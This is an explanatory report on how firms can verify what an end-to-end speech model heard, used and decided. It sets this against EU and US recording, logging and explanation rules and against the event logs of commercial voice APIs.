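# Verifying what an end-to-end speech model heard and decided, for regulatory compliance

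## What end-to-end speech models leave unrecorded

An end-to-end speech model is a neural network that takes in audio and produces text, speech or actions without first making a separate transcript. Companies use these models on phone lines and in apps to talk to customers and carry out tasks for them in other software, such as looking up an order, changing a booking or cancelling a policy. In the older arrangement, called a cascade, a speech recogniser (ASR, for automatic speech recognition) transcribes the caller's words, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser speaks it. A cascade always produces a transcript of the caller's words because the language model needs one as input. An end-to-end model can work without one, so the company may have no record of what the system understood or why it acted if a regulator, a court or a customer later asks.

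### The cancelled-policy call

In an invented example, the cancelled-policy call, a caller tells an insurer's voice agent, "I don't want to cancel the policy ending one-five," and the agent cancels it. The model may have misheard the sentence as "I want to cancel". It may have heard correctly but made the wrong decision and cancelled anyway. Or the firm may have misrecorded the call, so that the log is wrong about what the model heard or did. For example, a separate program might have written the logged transcript and dropped the "don't", while the answering model heard the whole sentence. These explanations can overlap, since the log can also be wrong about a call in which the model misheard or decided wrongly. But they need different repairs, and different people are probably to blame for each.

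In a cascade, an investigator can mostly tell a mishearing from a bad decision by reading the text string that the recogniser passed to the language model, because the model receives the caller's speech only in that form. If the caller's "don't" is missing from the string, the recogniser misheard. If the "don't" is there and the language model still issued the tool call (a structured instruction to other software, here "cancel policy 15"), the language model made the wrong decision. A wrong log is harder to rule out, though the investigator can listen to the recording, run the recogniser on it again and compare the results with the log. These checks assume that the firm kept the exact string, not a tidied copy.

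Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, sorted errors in a similar way. Billa paired each of several end-to-end models with a cascade built on the same language model, then examined the examples both got wrong. For one model, Ultravox, 81% of the shared errors when sorting news stories by topic had a correct transcript, so the fault lay in the language model's reasoning. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, 66% of the shared errors had a damaged transcript, and Billa notes that a single dropped negation can flip the answer. In another case, the recogniser turned "mountie" into "Amante", removing the clue that the answer was in Canada.

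A transcript does not show why the language model went wrong after receiving the right words. In one of Billa's examples, both systems filed a story about iTunes selling a Band Aid song under business instead of science and technology. The record contains the correct input and the wrong output, but none of the steps between them. A cascade's log of the cancelled-policy call could place the fault in the language model, but it would not show whether the model missed the "don't", followed an instruction in its prompt, or confused this sentence with an earlier one. It would therefore be unfair to hold end-to-end models to a standard of explanation that cascades never met. End-to-end models lose only the written record of what the system heard before it decided.

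### From sound to action

An end-to-end model first cuts the audio into short frames and encodes each one as either a vector (a list of numbers) or discrete tokens (entries from a fixed list). *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a current Alibaba model that uses vectors. It measures the sound in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, then shrinks the sequence sixteenfold, so that each vector covers about 160 milliseconds. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the same name that uses tokens. It cuts the sound into 80-millisecond frames and replaces each with eight tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 2,048 entries. One of the eight mainly tracks the linguistic content, and the other seven carry acoustic detail. A quickly spoken "don't", the word that decides the cancelled-policy call, lasts perhaps a fifth of a second, so it spans little more than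 one of Qwen's vectors, or two to three of Moshi's frames.

The encoded audio then passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network uses earlier positions in the sequence to help compute a new list of numbers for every position. This list is called a hidden state, written $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for position $i$ and layer $\ell$. Moshi's main network has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. If the caller's sentence takes three seconds, it produces about 38 frames and 1,200 hidden states, which contain about five million unlabelled numbers. How the model processed the "don't" is presumably encoded in these numbers, but no field records it, and the software ordinarily discards the states once the reply is finished.

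At the end of the stack, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix $W$ and turns the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h)$$

The model picks a token, feeds it back in and repeats. The output is text if the tokens stand for pieces of words; if they stand for sound, a decoder turns them into a waveform. A tool call is usually just text in an agreed format. For example, Qwen3-Omni, an earlier member of the Qwen family, writes its tool calls between special tags, according to *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026). The insurer's log would then contain "cancel policy 15", which records the action but not the sentence that prompted it. Many models, including Moshi, also pick their tokens partly at random, so the same audio can lead to different results in two runs.

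### What text each design exposes

Some end-to-end models take in audio and output only text. In Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, which Billa tested, an audio encoder feeds a language model, which writes a reply. These models do not transcribe the caller's words unless asked, and a product that speaks needs a synthesiser to turn the reply into audio. Both are old by the standards of late 2026, but they still matter as evidence because their weights are open and Billa could read and alter their hidden states.

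Other models generate speech directly but produce a text stream alongside it. Moshi predicts text tokens for its own words just ahead of the matching sound tokens, which improves the quality of what it says. It produces no such text for the caller. Défossez and colleagues left that out because transcribing the caller in real time would be hard, and because relying on an outside recogniser would defeat the purpose of an end-to-end system. While the caller talks and Moshi stays silent, the text stream fills with padding tokens. In the cancelled-policy call, the stream would therefore be blank during the seconds an auditor cares about. Researchers still use this design. *RetroThinker* (September 2026) sets out the same three streams: the caller's audio, the system's text and the system's audio.

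The Qwen Omni models divide the work between two networks. The Thinker takes in the audio and writes text for reasoning, dialogue and tool use, and the Talker produces the speech. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a Talker that draws on the multimodal input as well as the Thinker's text, so the speech could in principle differ from the text. Whether the text accurately reflects what the model does is a separate question. The realtime version of Qwen3.8-Omni also runs in a non-thinking mode to keep its replies quick, so it writes no reasoning before it answers.

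The 2025 survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* describes SpeechGPT, which writes out its whole answer before speaking it, and Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni, which emit text and speech on separate channels with the speech slightly delayed. In all three, the text covers the model's side of the conversation.

Most firms will use end-to-end speech models as closed commercial services, which give the customer access to the inputs and outputs but not the hidden states. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* describes voice-to-voice interaction with models such as gpt-realtime-2.1 as having no intermediate speech-to-text step. A customer can have a separate speech recogniser transcribe the call, but that transcript comes from a different program than the one that handled the call. OpenAI launched its newer GPT-Live series in July 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Live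 voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release*). Google announced its latest model, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December (Mediasat, 2026, *Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate*).

These newer services make it harder to establish which component made a decision. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* explains that GPT-Live-1 can listen and talk at the same time and can hand deeper reasoning and actions to other models and tools. In the cancelled-policy call, a voice model could pass on "customer wants policy 15 cancelled" to a second model, which would then act correctly on a false message. Gemini 4 Live replies at once and keeps the conversation going while it works through its tool calls in parallel, so it may say "let me see to that" before anything is settled. In Antigravity, Google's platform for coding with AI agents, developers can approve routine steps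 aloud, but Mediasat reports that high-impact actions still need a click. The click records what the user wanted, independently of what the model heard.

Finally, a few models use no text at any stage. dGSLM, a dialogue model from 2023, represents both speakers only as streams of sound tokens. Défossez and colleagues call it a proof of concept because it does not run live, and they say that models trained only on speech show "poor-to-nonexistent" factual knowledge and reasoning, which is reason enough for an insurer to avoid them. Speech Technology's *Deepgram Achieves Key Milestone in Delivering a Speech-to-Speech Architecture*, an undated product notice, reports that the voice company Deepgram has joined the hidden states of a recogniser, a language model and a synthesiser without converting to text between them, and that developers can decode those states into text at specific points.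 The decoded text would provide something like the missing checkpoint, but the notice gives no error rate for the decoding and describes a model that had not yet reached production. The hidden states also may not contain the words to decode. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) found the spoken word among ten candidates about 62% of the time in a model trained on mixed speech and text, but only 0.2% of the time in a text model further trained on speech alone.

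### Perceived, used and decided

"Heard" and "decided" are words for people, so a claim that a network heard or decided something can't be tested until someone specifies which observations would count for or against it.

A model perceived something in its input if an investigator can recover it from the model's hidden states. For the cancelled-policy call, the investigator could run the model on many recordings with and without the "don't" and train a simple classifier to tell the resulting states apart. If the classifier works on new recordings and also detects the "don't" in the states from the caller's own recording, the model perceived it. This is a weak sense of "perceived", because just after encoding, the states are still close to the sound itself and nearly everything in the audio can be recovered from them. A claim that the model perceived the "don't" should therefore include the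 layer where the investigator found it and the method used.

A model used a piece of information if changing that information changes the result. To test whether the model used the "don't", the investigator alters the hidden states so that they no longer carry the negation, or carry its opposite, and checks whether the model still cancels. If it cancels both with and without the change, the "don't" did not affect its decision.

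The model's decision is the action or answer it was committed to. One can test for commitment by stopping a run at some moment and having the model finish it many times from there. The model was committed by that moment if nearly every continuation ends in the same action, such as a cancellation, but not if the endings vary. Commitment happens no later than the tool call and may happen earlier, possibly before the caller has stopped speaking.

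Billa's results show that a speech model can encode information about a voice but make little use of it. In Ultravox, a simple regression on the last layer examined could still partly predict the pitch of the voice ($R^2$ of 0.31, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average). Yet when Billa removed the directions that carry pitch and loudness, accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points on recognising emotion in television dialogue and 4 points on detecting sarcasm. The same operation lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on the emotion task by 18 points, so how much a model relies on these features varies from model to model.

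In these terms, a call is misheard if the negation cannot be recovered from the layers where the model computes its reply. If the negation can be recovered there but altering it does not change the reply, the model represented the word but did not use it, and the call counts as misdecided. All three definitions depend only on the model, not on the log, so a log can be checked against them.

### Why firms accept the loss

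Speed is the reason developers give most readily for building end-to-end models. Défossez and colleagues put the delay of a typical 2024 cascade at several seconds, because each stage adds its own delay. The average gap between speakers in natural conversation is 230 milliseconds across ten languages. They also point out that a cascade treats conversation as a series of separate turns, although people talk over each other for 10 to 20% of speaking time. Moshi responds in about 200 milliseconds in practice. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* gives 0.39 seconds for Gemini 4 Live, down from more than a second for its predecessor. The Qwen Team measured about one second to the first sound from Qwen3.8-Omni's realtime service, network transit included. These figures come from the developers, who did not all measure the same thing. Billa asserts that cascades have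 both lower delay and lower cost, but Billa's experiments measured accuracy and agreement, not delay. A well-built cascade could well respond faster than a slow end-to-end model.

Developers also want to keep the tone, emphasis and hesitation that a transcript omits, because these can change what a sentence means. OpenAI lists tone and inflection, along with lower delay, as benefits of skipping the text step. But a model with access to the sound does not necessarily benefit from it. On the television dialogue, Ultravox identified the emotion 39.8% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 43.6%, while a cascade given only the words scored 51.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model, matched the cascade on emotion and beat it on sarcasm, 68.1% to 60.0%. All of these models have been superseded, and current ones may do considerably better.

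Many of the public claims that end-to-end models cannot be used in regulated work come from companies that sell cascades. Speech Technology's *Boost.ai Introduces Adaptive Voice*, also undated, is a typical example. Boost.ai sells a speech-to-speech product, a cascade, and now a service that switches between them, moving to the cascade when "complexity or regulation requires it". Its chief executive, Jerry Haywood, says that until now firms had to choose voice AI that "either felt human or stayed compliant". He may be right, but the announcement names no rule that a speech-to-speech model would break, so readers cannot check his claim.

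## What regulators require to be recorded and explained

None of the main EU and US rules on logging, call recording or explanation requires a transcript, so it is hard to identify the rule that Boost.ai's chief executive referred to without naming. Depending on the industry and what the voice agent does, a firm may have to keep the call audio or a log of software events, and it may have to give the affected person an explanation. These requirements depend very little on how the model works internally. The explanation is the hardest requirement to meet because some laws require the actual reasons for a decision.

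### Which voice systems count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, listed by sector in Annex I, or if its intended purpose appears in Annex III. Some duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, and others on the deployer, the firm that uses it. An insurer that builds its own agent on a speech model it bought may be both provider and deployer.

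Annex III goes by purpose, so the same speech model can be high-risk on one phone line and not on the next.

| Voice use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls by urgency or dispatching ambulances | High-risk (Annex III, point 5) |
| Interviewing or ranking job applicants | High-risk (point 4) |
| Scoring call-centre staff on how they handle calls | High-risk (point 4) |
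| Assessing whether a caller is creditworthy | High-risk, except to detect fraud (point 5) |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life or health insurance | High-risk (point 5) |
| Inferring customers' emotions from their voices | High-risk (point 1) |
| Inferring the emotions of employees or students | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5) |
| Answering questions, changing bookings, cancelling a policy on request | Usually not high-risk |

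A provider can claim an exemption for a system with a listed purpose if the system does not profile people and either performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise has no material influence on the decision. A voice agent that only notes when a job applicant is free for an interview might qualify, but one that rates the applicant's answers would not. The provider has to document its assessment before it markets the system. The European Commission's guidance on these borderline cases was still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

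The insurer's agent in the cancelled-policy call is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, so the Act's rules on logs would not cover the call. Even if the policy was life insurance, the agent was carrying out what it took to be a request, not assessing a risk or setting a price. The insurer must still make sure callers know they are talking to a machine. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that these transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026.

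### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. The legislators said they did this because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties.

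A system on the market before its compliance date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Vendors of voice agents often replace the underlying models, and lawyers will probably argue over whether a new model version counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that starts triaging emergency calls with a speech model in early 2027, and doesn't significantly change the system's design, could therefore run it for more than three years before the logging rules apply.

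### Event logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use and notice when it creates a risk or when someone has substantially modified it.

The EU AI Act does not specify most of what logs must contain. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by matching them against a database. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input data that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a model that triages emergency calls. Article 12 does not expressly require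 keeping the caller's audio, though that would be the obvious way to make the model's behaviour traceable.

Engineers have filled the gap with what their software already records. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* interprets Article 12 as calling for an inference log, which records details of each model run. A provider could use it to find the inputs that trigger unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, describes typical logs as covering inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, and argues that this is too little where people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to breakdowns in delegation, oversight or the repair of misunderstandings. In the cancelled-policy call, the agent might have asked, "So I'll cancel fifteen, is that right?", and the caller might have said "no"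 while the agent was still talking. A log of outputs and tool calls could miss that exchange. The paper's standard is stricter than the text of Article 12, but a regulator could adopt it when deciding what traceability requires.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires. For other organisations, six months is short, because an applicant who learns a year after a voice interview that the system may have misunderstood her could find that the firm had lawfully deleted the evidence.

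A provider that buys its speech model from a vendor also depends on that vendor for much of this. Article 25, which the European Union tightened in the Omnibus, requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs to comply. If a customer turns a vendor's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the vendor must supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. A vendor does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching these duties.

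ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard for logging events in AI systems, should eventually settle more of the detail. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model. Voting on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the entry at Serbia's standards institute (ISS). StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* now lists a final draft, and *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry at the German standards body DIN, already numbers it ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The European version is further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the Annex III duties begin. Firms that follow the standard will gain a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites the European version in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, there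 is no agreed technical standard for checking a vendor's claim that its logs "meet Article 12".

### Interpreting the output and explaining the decision

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, interpret its output correctly, override the output and stop the system.

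Overseeing a live conversation is difficult because a voice agent may answer and send a tool call within a second, which doesn't give a supervisor the minute they could spend on a written recommendation. A firm could instead hold back any consequential action, such as assigning a low priority to an emergency call, until a person approves it. That person would need to see more than "low priority". Otherwise, they would have to replay the call to find out whether the model missed "he's stopped breathing".

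Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an Annex III system played in a deployer's decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

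It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed the parts of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties of providers and deployers, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which generally applied from 2 August 2026. A rejected job applicant could argue that the right already exists because Annex III already lists recruitment. A firm would answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. The firm's reading seems more natural, but the text is not conclusive.

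### Emotion in the voice

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not change it. According to the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban does not cover tracking customers' anger, which is a high-risk use.

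These rules suit a product whose stated purpose is to detect emotion. End-to-end speech models are harder to classify because they receive tone along with the words and may respond to it without being instructed to. Suppose a company uses one on its internal human-resources line, and the agent becomes more conciliatory whenever an employee sounds upset. The model doesn't output a label such as "angry", and the company may never have wanted one. Whether the company is using AI to infer emotions depends partly on the law, because the Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose. It also depends on whether the model's answers change with the tone of voice, which can be tested by varying the tone while keeping the words fixed.

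### Explanations under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more calls than the AI Act's high-risk rules, because a recording of an identifiable caller is personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to automated decision-making can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right applies at least to decisions under Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

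*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, C-203/22) is the leading ruling on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal. A court-appointed expert thought that the company should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

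The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet that requirement, because she could not be expected to understand it. An account of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from explaining it. If the company's actual profiling differed from what it had described to her, it had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

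Under this ruling, an explanation of a speech model's decision can be short but is hard to verify. The insurer could tell the caller, "Our system understood that you wanted to cancel. If it had registered the word 'don't', it would have kept the policy." But if the model did register the "don't" and cancelled for some other reason, this explanation would fail the Court's test even though any customer could follow it, because it describes a procedure that the insurer never applied.

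The caller would first have to show that Article 22 covers her case. She could argue that cancelling a contract has legal effects and that no person took part. The insurer could reply that it decided nothing about her and only carried out an instruction, even if the instruction was wrong. Her argument is probably stronger if the agent had any discretion, such as choosing between cancelling and offering a pause. A firm also cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by having someone else take the final step. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when another firm "draws strongly" on it to make or end a contract. By analogy, a voice model that passes "customer wants policy 15 cancelled" to a second model may already have taken the relevant decision. The Commission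 proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so its scope may change.

Even where Article 22 does not apply, the caller can ask for a copy of her personal data and check whether it is correct. The Court of Justice noted that data a firm generates about someone also counts as personal data. An entry reading "customer requested cancellation" would therefore count, and she could ask the insurer to correct it. If the insurer or its vendor claims that a trade secret prevents disclosure, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

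Data protection law also bars firms from keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires, so an insurer cannot store every call indefinitely in case a dispute arises. A caller can use the right of access to get a copy of a recording the insurer still holds, but not of one it has deleted on schedule.

### Call recordings and records in finance

MiFID II, the main EU directive on investment services, requires investment firms to record telephone conversations that relate to client orders or to trading on the firm's own account, including conversations that were meant to lead to a transaction but did not. Firms must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and give clients a copy on request. The detailed rules also require a format that allows playback and prevents anyone from altering or deleting the original.

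MiFID II requires firms to keep the audio, which the AI Act does not expressly do, but it does not require a transcript or a record of how the firm understood the client. If a human broker mishears "don't sell", the recording shows what the client said, and the broker can testify about what they heard and why they acted. If a voice agent makes the same mistake, the recording still proves the client's words, but no witness can explain how the agent interpreted them or why it acted as it did. The insurer in the cancelled-policy call would have this recording duty only if the call concerned an investment service.

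The US rules for brokers focus more on documents. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep communications relating to their business and records of customer orders for at least three years. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires them to keep records under its own rules for six years unless another period is specified. Neither body generally requires brokers to record phone calls, but FINRA requires it of some firms that employ many people from previously disciplined brokers. SEC rules require firms to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that lets the firm recreate the original after any change.

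A voice agent does not fit neatly into this division between speech and documents, because it can generate text, transcripts and tool calls while it talks. A broker may have no duty to record a call with a human adviser, but some of this material is probably a business communication or order record, which the broker must keep. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers on a July 2026 panel agreed that the SEC and FINRA had no retention rules specific to AI, and that existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. Red Oak, the compliance technology firm that convened the panel, had an interest in firms taking the problem seriously, but the point about existing rules matches FINRA's own position.

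FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025 with a new section on generative AI, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI* (2025). FINRA suggests in that section, *GenAI*, that firms monitor prompts, responses and outputs. This may include storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check the results. FINRA also warns that "complicated, multi-step agent reasoning" can make the outcomes of AI agents hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, monitor its access to other systems and keep a person involved.

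FINRA presents the items on this list as matters that firms "may want to consider", and describes the whole report as an evolving resource for firms. The binding duties come from its existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping. Still, a broker that ignored the suggestions and then could not reconstruct an unauthorised trade would struggle to persuade an examiner that its supervision was reasonable. The suggestions also leave a gap for voice agents, because the "prompt" in a spoken conversation is largely the caller's audio, and a firm that stores only a text transcript has not stored what the model received.

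### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US rule on credit refusals comes closest to requiring a company to disclose what its model used. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must also keep a consumer's application, and any written or recorded information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant.

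The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that this duty to give specific reasons applies equally to complex algorithms, and that a lender cannot use its model's opacity as an excuse. The Bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty rests on the statute, which the Bureau cannot withdraw, and on Regulation B. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to change Regulation B dealt with other matters, chiefly whether lenders are liable for policies that unintentionally harm protected groups. Lenders should therefore treat the duty as fully in force.

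Suppose a lender uses an end-to-end model to interview loan applicants and recommend whom to approve. The model recommends refusing an applicant, and the lender's notice gives the reason as "insufficient income". That may be true, but the model also received the applicant's accent and hesitations, and the lender cannot establish from the call record alone that they had no influence. If they influenced the recommendation, the notice is inaccurate, and the lender may also have discriminated on the basis of national origin, which the same Act forbids.

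### Does the law demand access to internal states?

Current rules do not require firms to open up a model and show a regulator what happened inside it, although discussions of AI compliance often claim that they do. Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers events, Article 13 requires output that deployers can interpret, and MiFID II covers recordings, but none of them mentions hidden states. The Court of Justice has also held that a detailed technical account does not count as an explanation to the person affected.

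Annex VII of the AI Act lets an independent assessor demand access to a trained model and its relevant parameters, but only when this is necessary and every other reasonable means has proved insufficient. For Annex III systems, outside assessment is currently limited to biometric uses, which include emotion recognition. Providers of recruitment, credit and emergency-triage systems assess their own systems. Market surveillance authorities can also demand a high-risk system's source code when testing and documentation are not enough. Parameters are the model's fixed weights, so an examiner would also need a call's audio and settings to recompute the model's hidden states during that call.

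Requiring firms to store hidden states for every call would also be expensive. At the size given earlier for Moshi, the states of the main network alone come to about 1.6 million numbers per second. At two bytes each, a five-minute call would fill roughly a gigabyte, about 400 times the space of ordinary telephone audio. The states would probably count as personal data too, because they carry information about the caller's voice. It would make more sense for most firms to keep what they need to run the model again.

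The law could give a firm good reason to examine a model's internals, even though it doesn't require this. The texts use open terms such as "appropriate", "meaningful" and "interpret", and Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools that are available, so regulators could expect more as those tools improve. More importantly, C-203/22 and Regulation B require explanations that are true of the system. A firm can try to meet that requirement by testing only the model's answers, but where those tests cannot separate two explanations, evidence from hidden states may be the only way to find out which one is correct.

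### Five questions for an investigation

The legal duties can be restated as five questions about a disputed call. Recordings and logs can answer the three about the audio, the action and the record itself. The other two, about what the model took from the audio and what it used, require evidence from the model.

1. **What audio reached the model?** MiFID II requires investment firms to keep the conversation, but a recording made on the phone line can differ from what the model received if the connection dropped a fragment or software suppressed it as noise. In the cancelled-policy call, a clear "don't" on the insurer's recording does not prove that the model ever received the word.

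2. **What did the model take from it?** The caller's right to check and correct her data depends on this, because "customer requested cancellation" is a claim about her. Here the investigator wants to know whether the model perceived the negation.

3. **Which of that did it use?** C-203/22 refers to principles "actually applied", and Regulation B to factors actually considered. For a lender the pressing case may be an accent, for an employer an upset tone of voice, and for the insurer the word "don't".

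4. **What did it decide and do?** The logs under Article 12, the SEC's order records and FINRA's suggestions on agents all bear on this. The spoken reply and the action can disagree, as when an agent says "I've left that policy in place" and sends the instruction to cancel it.

5. **Is the record genuine?** MiFID II and the SEC's rules protect stored records against undetected changes, which does not make a record accurate when the firm creates it. Perfect storage would also preserve a transcript that lacked the "don't" from the start.

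## Transcripts and event logs from deployed voice systems

A firm that runs a voice agent on OpenAI's Realtime API, Google's Gemini Live API or Amazon's Nova Sonic can log the events that the service sends during a call, along with a transcript of both speakers. These records are good evidence of which actions the agent took, but much weaker evidence of what the model understood, because on OpenAI's service a separate speech recogniser transcribes the caller. The agent's side of the transcript can also be wrong, and developers have reported whole passages of speech missing from it.

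### One turn on OpenAI's Realtime API

Suppose the insurer in the cancelled-policy call runs its agent on the Realtime API. OpenAI's *Realtime*, a reference for developers, lists the events that the service and the insurer's software exchange. The caller's sentence and the agent's reply would leave these records:

| Step | Record | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's audio enters a buffer | None, unless the insurer keeps a copy | The insurer's phone system or software |
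| The service detects speech | Start and end times, in milliseconds | A speech detector |
| The service adds the turn to the conversation | An ID for the new message | OpenAI's server |
| A recogniser transcribes the turn | Input transcript, if the insurer has enabled it | A separate speech recogniser |
| The model replies | Speech in small chunks, an output transcript and any tool calls | The answering model |
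| The reply ends | A status, such as completed or cancelled, and token counts | OpenAI's server |
| The caller interrupts | The point where playback stopped | OpenAI's server or the insurer's software, depending on the connection |

The service can filter out noise before the audio reaches the speech detector and the model, but OpenAI leaves this filter off by default. A firm can retrieve the caller's audio after filtering and speech detection, which is the closest available record of the model's input. It presumably has to do this while the session is open, and a session lasts at most 60 minutes.

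The standard detector detects speech by volume. By default, it includes the 300 milliseconds of sound before it registers speech and ends the turn after 500 milliseconds of silence. If a caller mumbled "I don't" and raised her voice on "want to cancel", part of the "don't" could never reach the model. If she said "I want to cancel", paused for a second and added "no, leave that one", the agent might answer only the first half. An investigator can line up the logged times with the phone recording and listen to what fell outside the turn.

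The detector can also miss speech that the model picks up. A firm can set a timeout after which the service passes audio with no detected speech to the model, so that the agent prompts the caller to continue. OpenAI warns that this audio may contain speech that the detector missed, and that the model may respond to it. The log would then show a silence followed by a relevant answer.

Input transcription is off by default. When a firm enables it, the recogniser works in parallel with the answering model and may finish after the reply. OpenAI tells developers to treat the text as "guidance of input audio content rather than precisely what the model heard". A firm can also give the recogniser a list of words to expect, so an unclear passage might be transcribed as "cancel" partly because the insurer had listed that word. The service can include the probabilities the recogniser assigned to its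 text. A low probability could flag a doubtful "don't", but it measures the recogniser's confidence, not the answering model's. The insurer should log which recogniser it used, because OpenAI plans to shut down five of the eight recognisers it lists. The shutdown is planned for 26 February 2027, after which the insurer could no longer rerun those recognisers through OpenAI's service to check an old transcript.

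Even a complete log of a conversation can include messages that are no longer in the model's input. When a conversation exceeds the model's input limit, the service drops the oldest messages unless the firm has disabled this. For example, if a caller tells an insurer at the start, "I'm only calling about the car policy," the log would still show that sentence after the service had dropped it from the input.

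Transcripts and event logs may omit the end of a phone call. A developer's post from May, *Realtime SIP caller hangup still drops final input transcription events* (2026), reports that OpenAI closes the connection as soon as a caller hangs up, so pending transcripts and tool-call events never arrive. If a caller says "I said don't" and immediately hangs up, the event log might have no record of those words.

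Keypad presses avoid most of these problems. On phone connections, the service reports each key the caller presses and when it received the keypress. If the insurer had asked the caller to press 1 to confirm a cancellation, the log would show whether she did.

### How Google and Amazon describe their transcripts

Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, which covers the current Gemini 3.8 Live, describes input and output transcripts as two options that a firm has to switch on. The description does not name the model that writes the transcripts. Transcripts also arrive independently of other messages, with no guaranteed ordering, according to GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.Live.Transcription*, the documentation of a third-party software library. An investigator therefore can't conclude from their order in the log that a caller's "yes" came before the agent's action.

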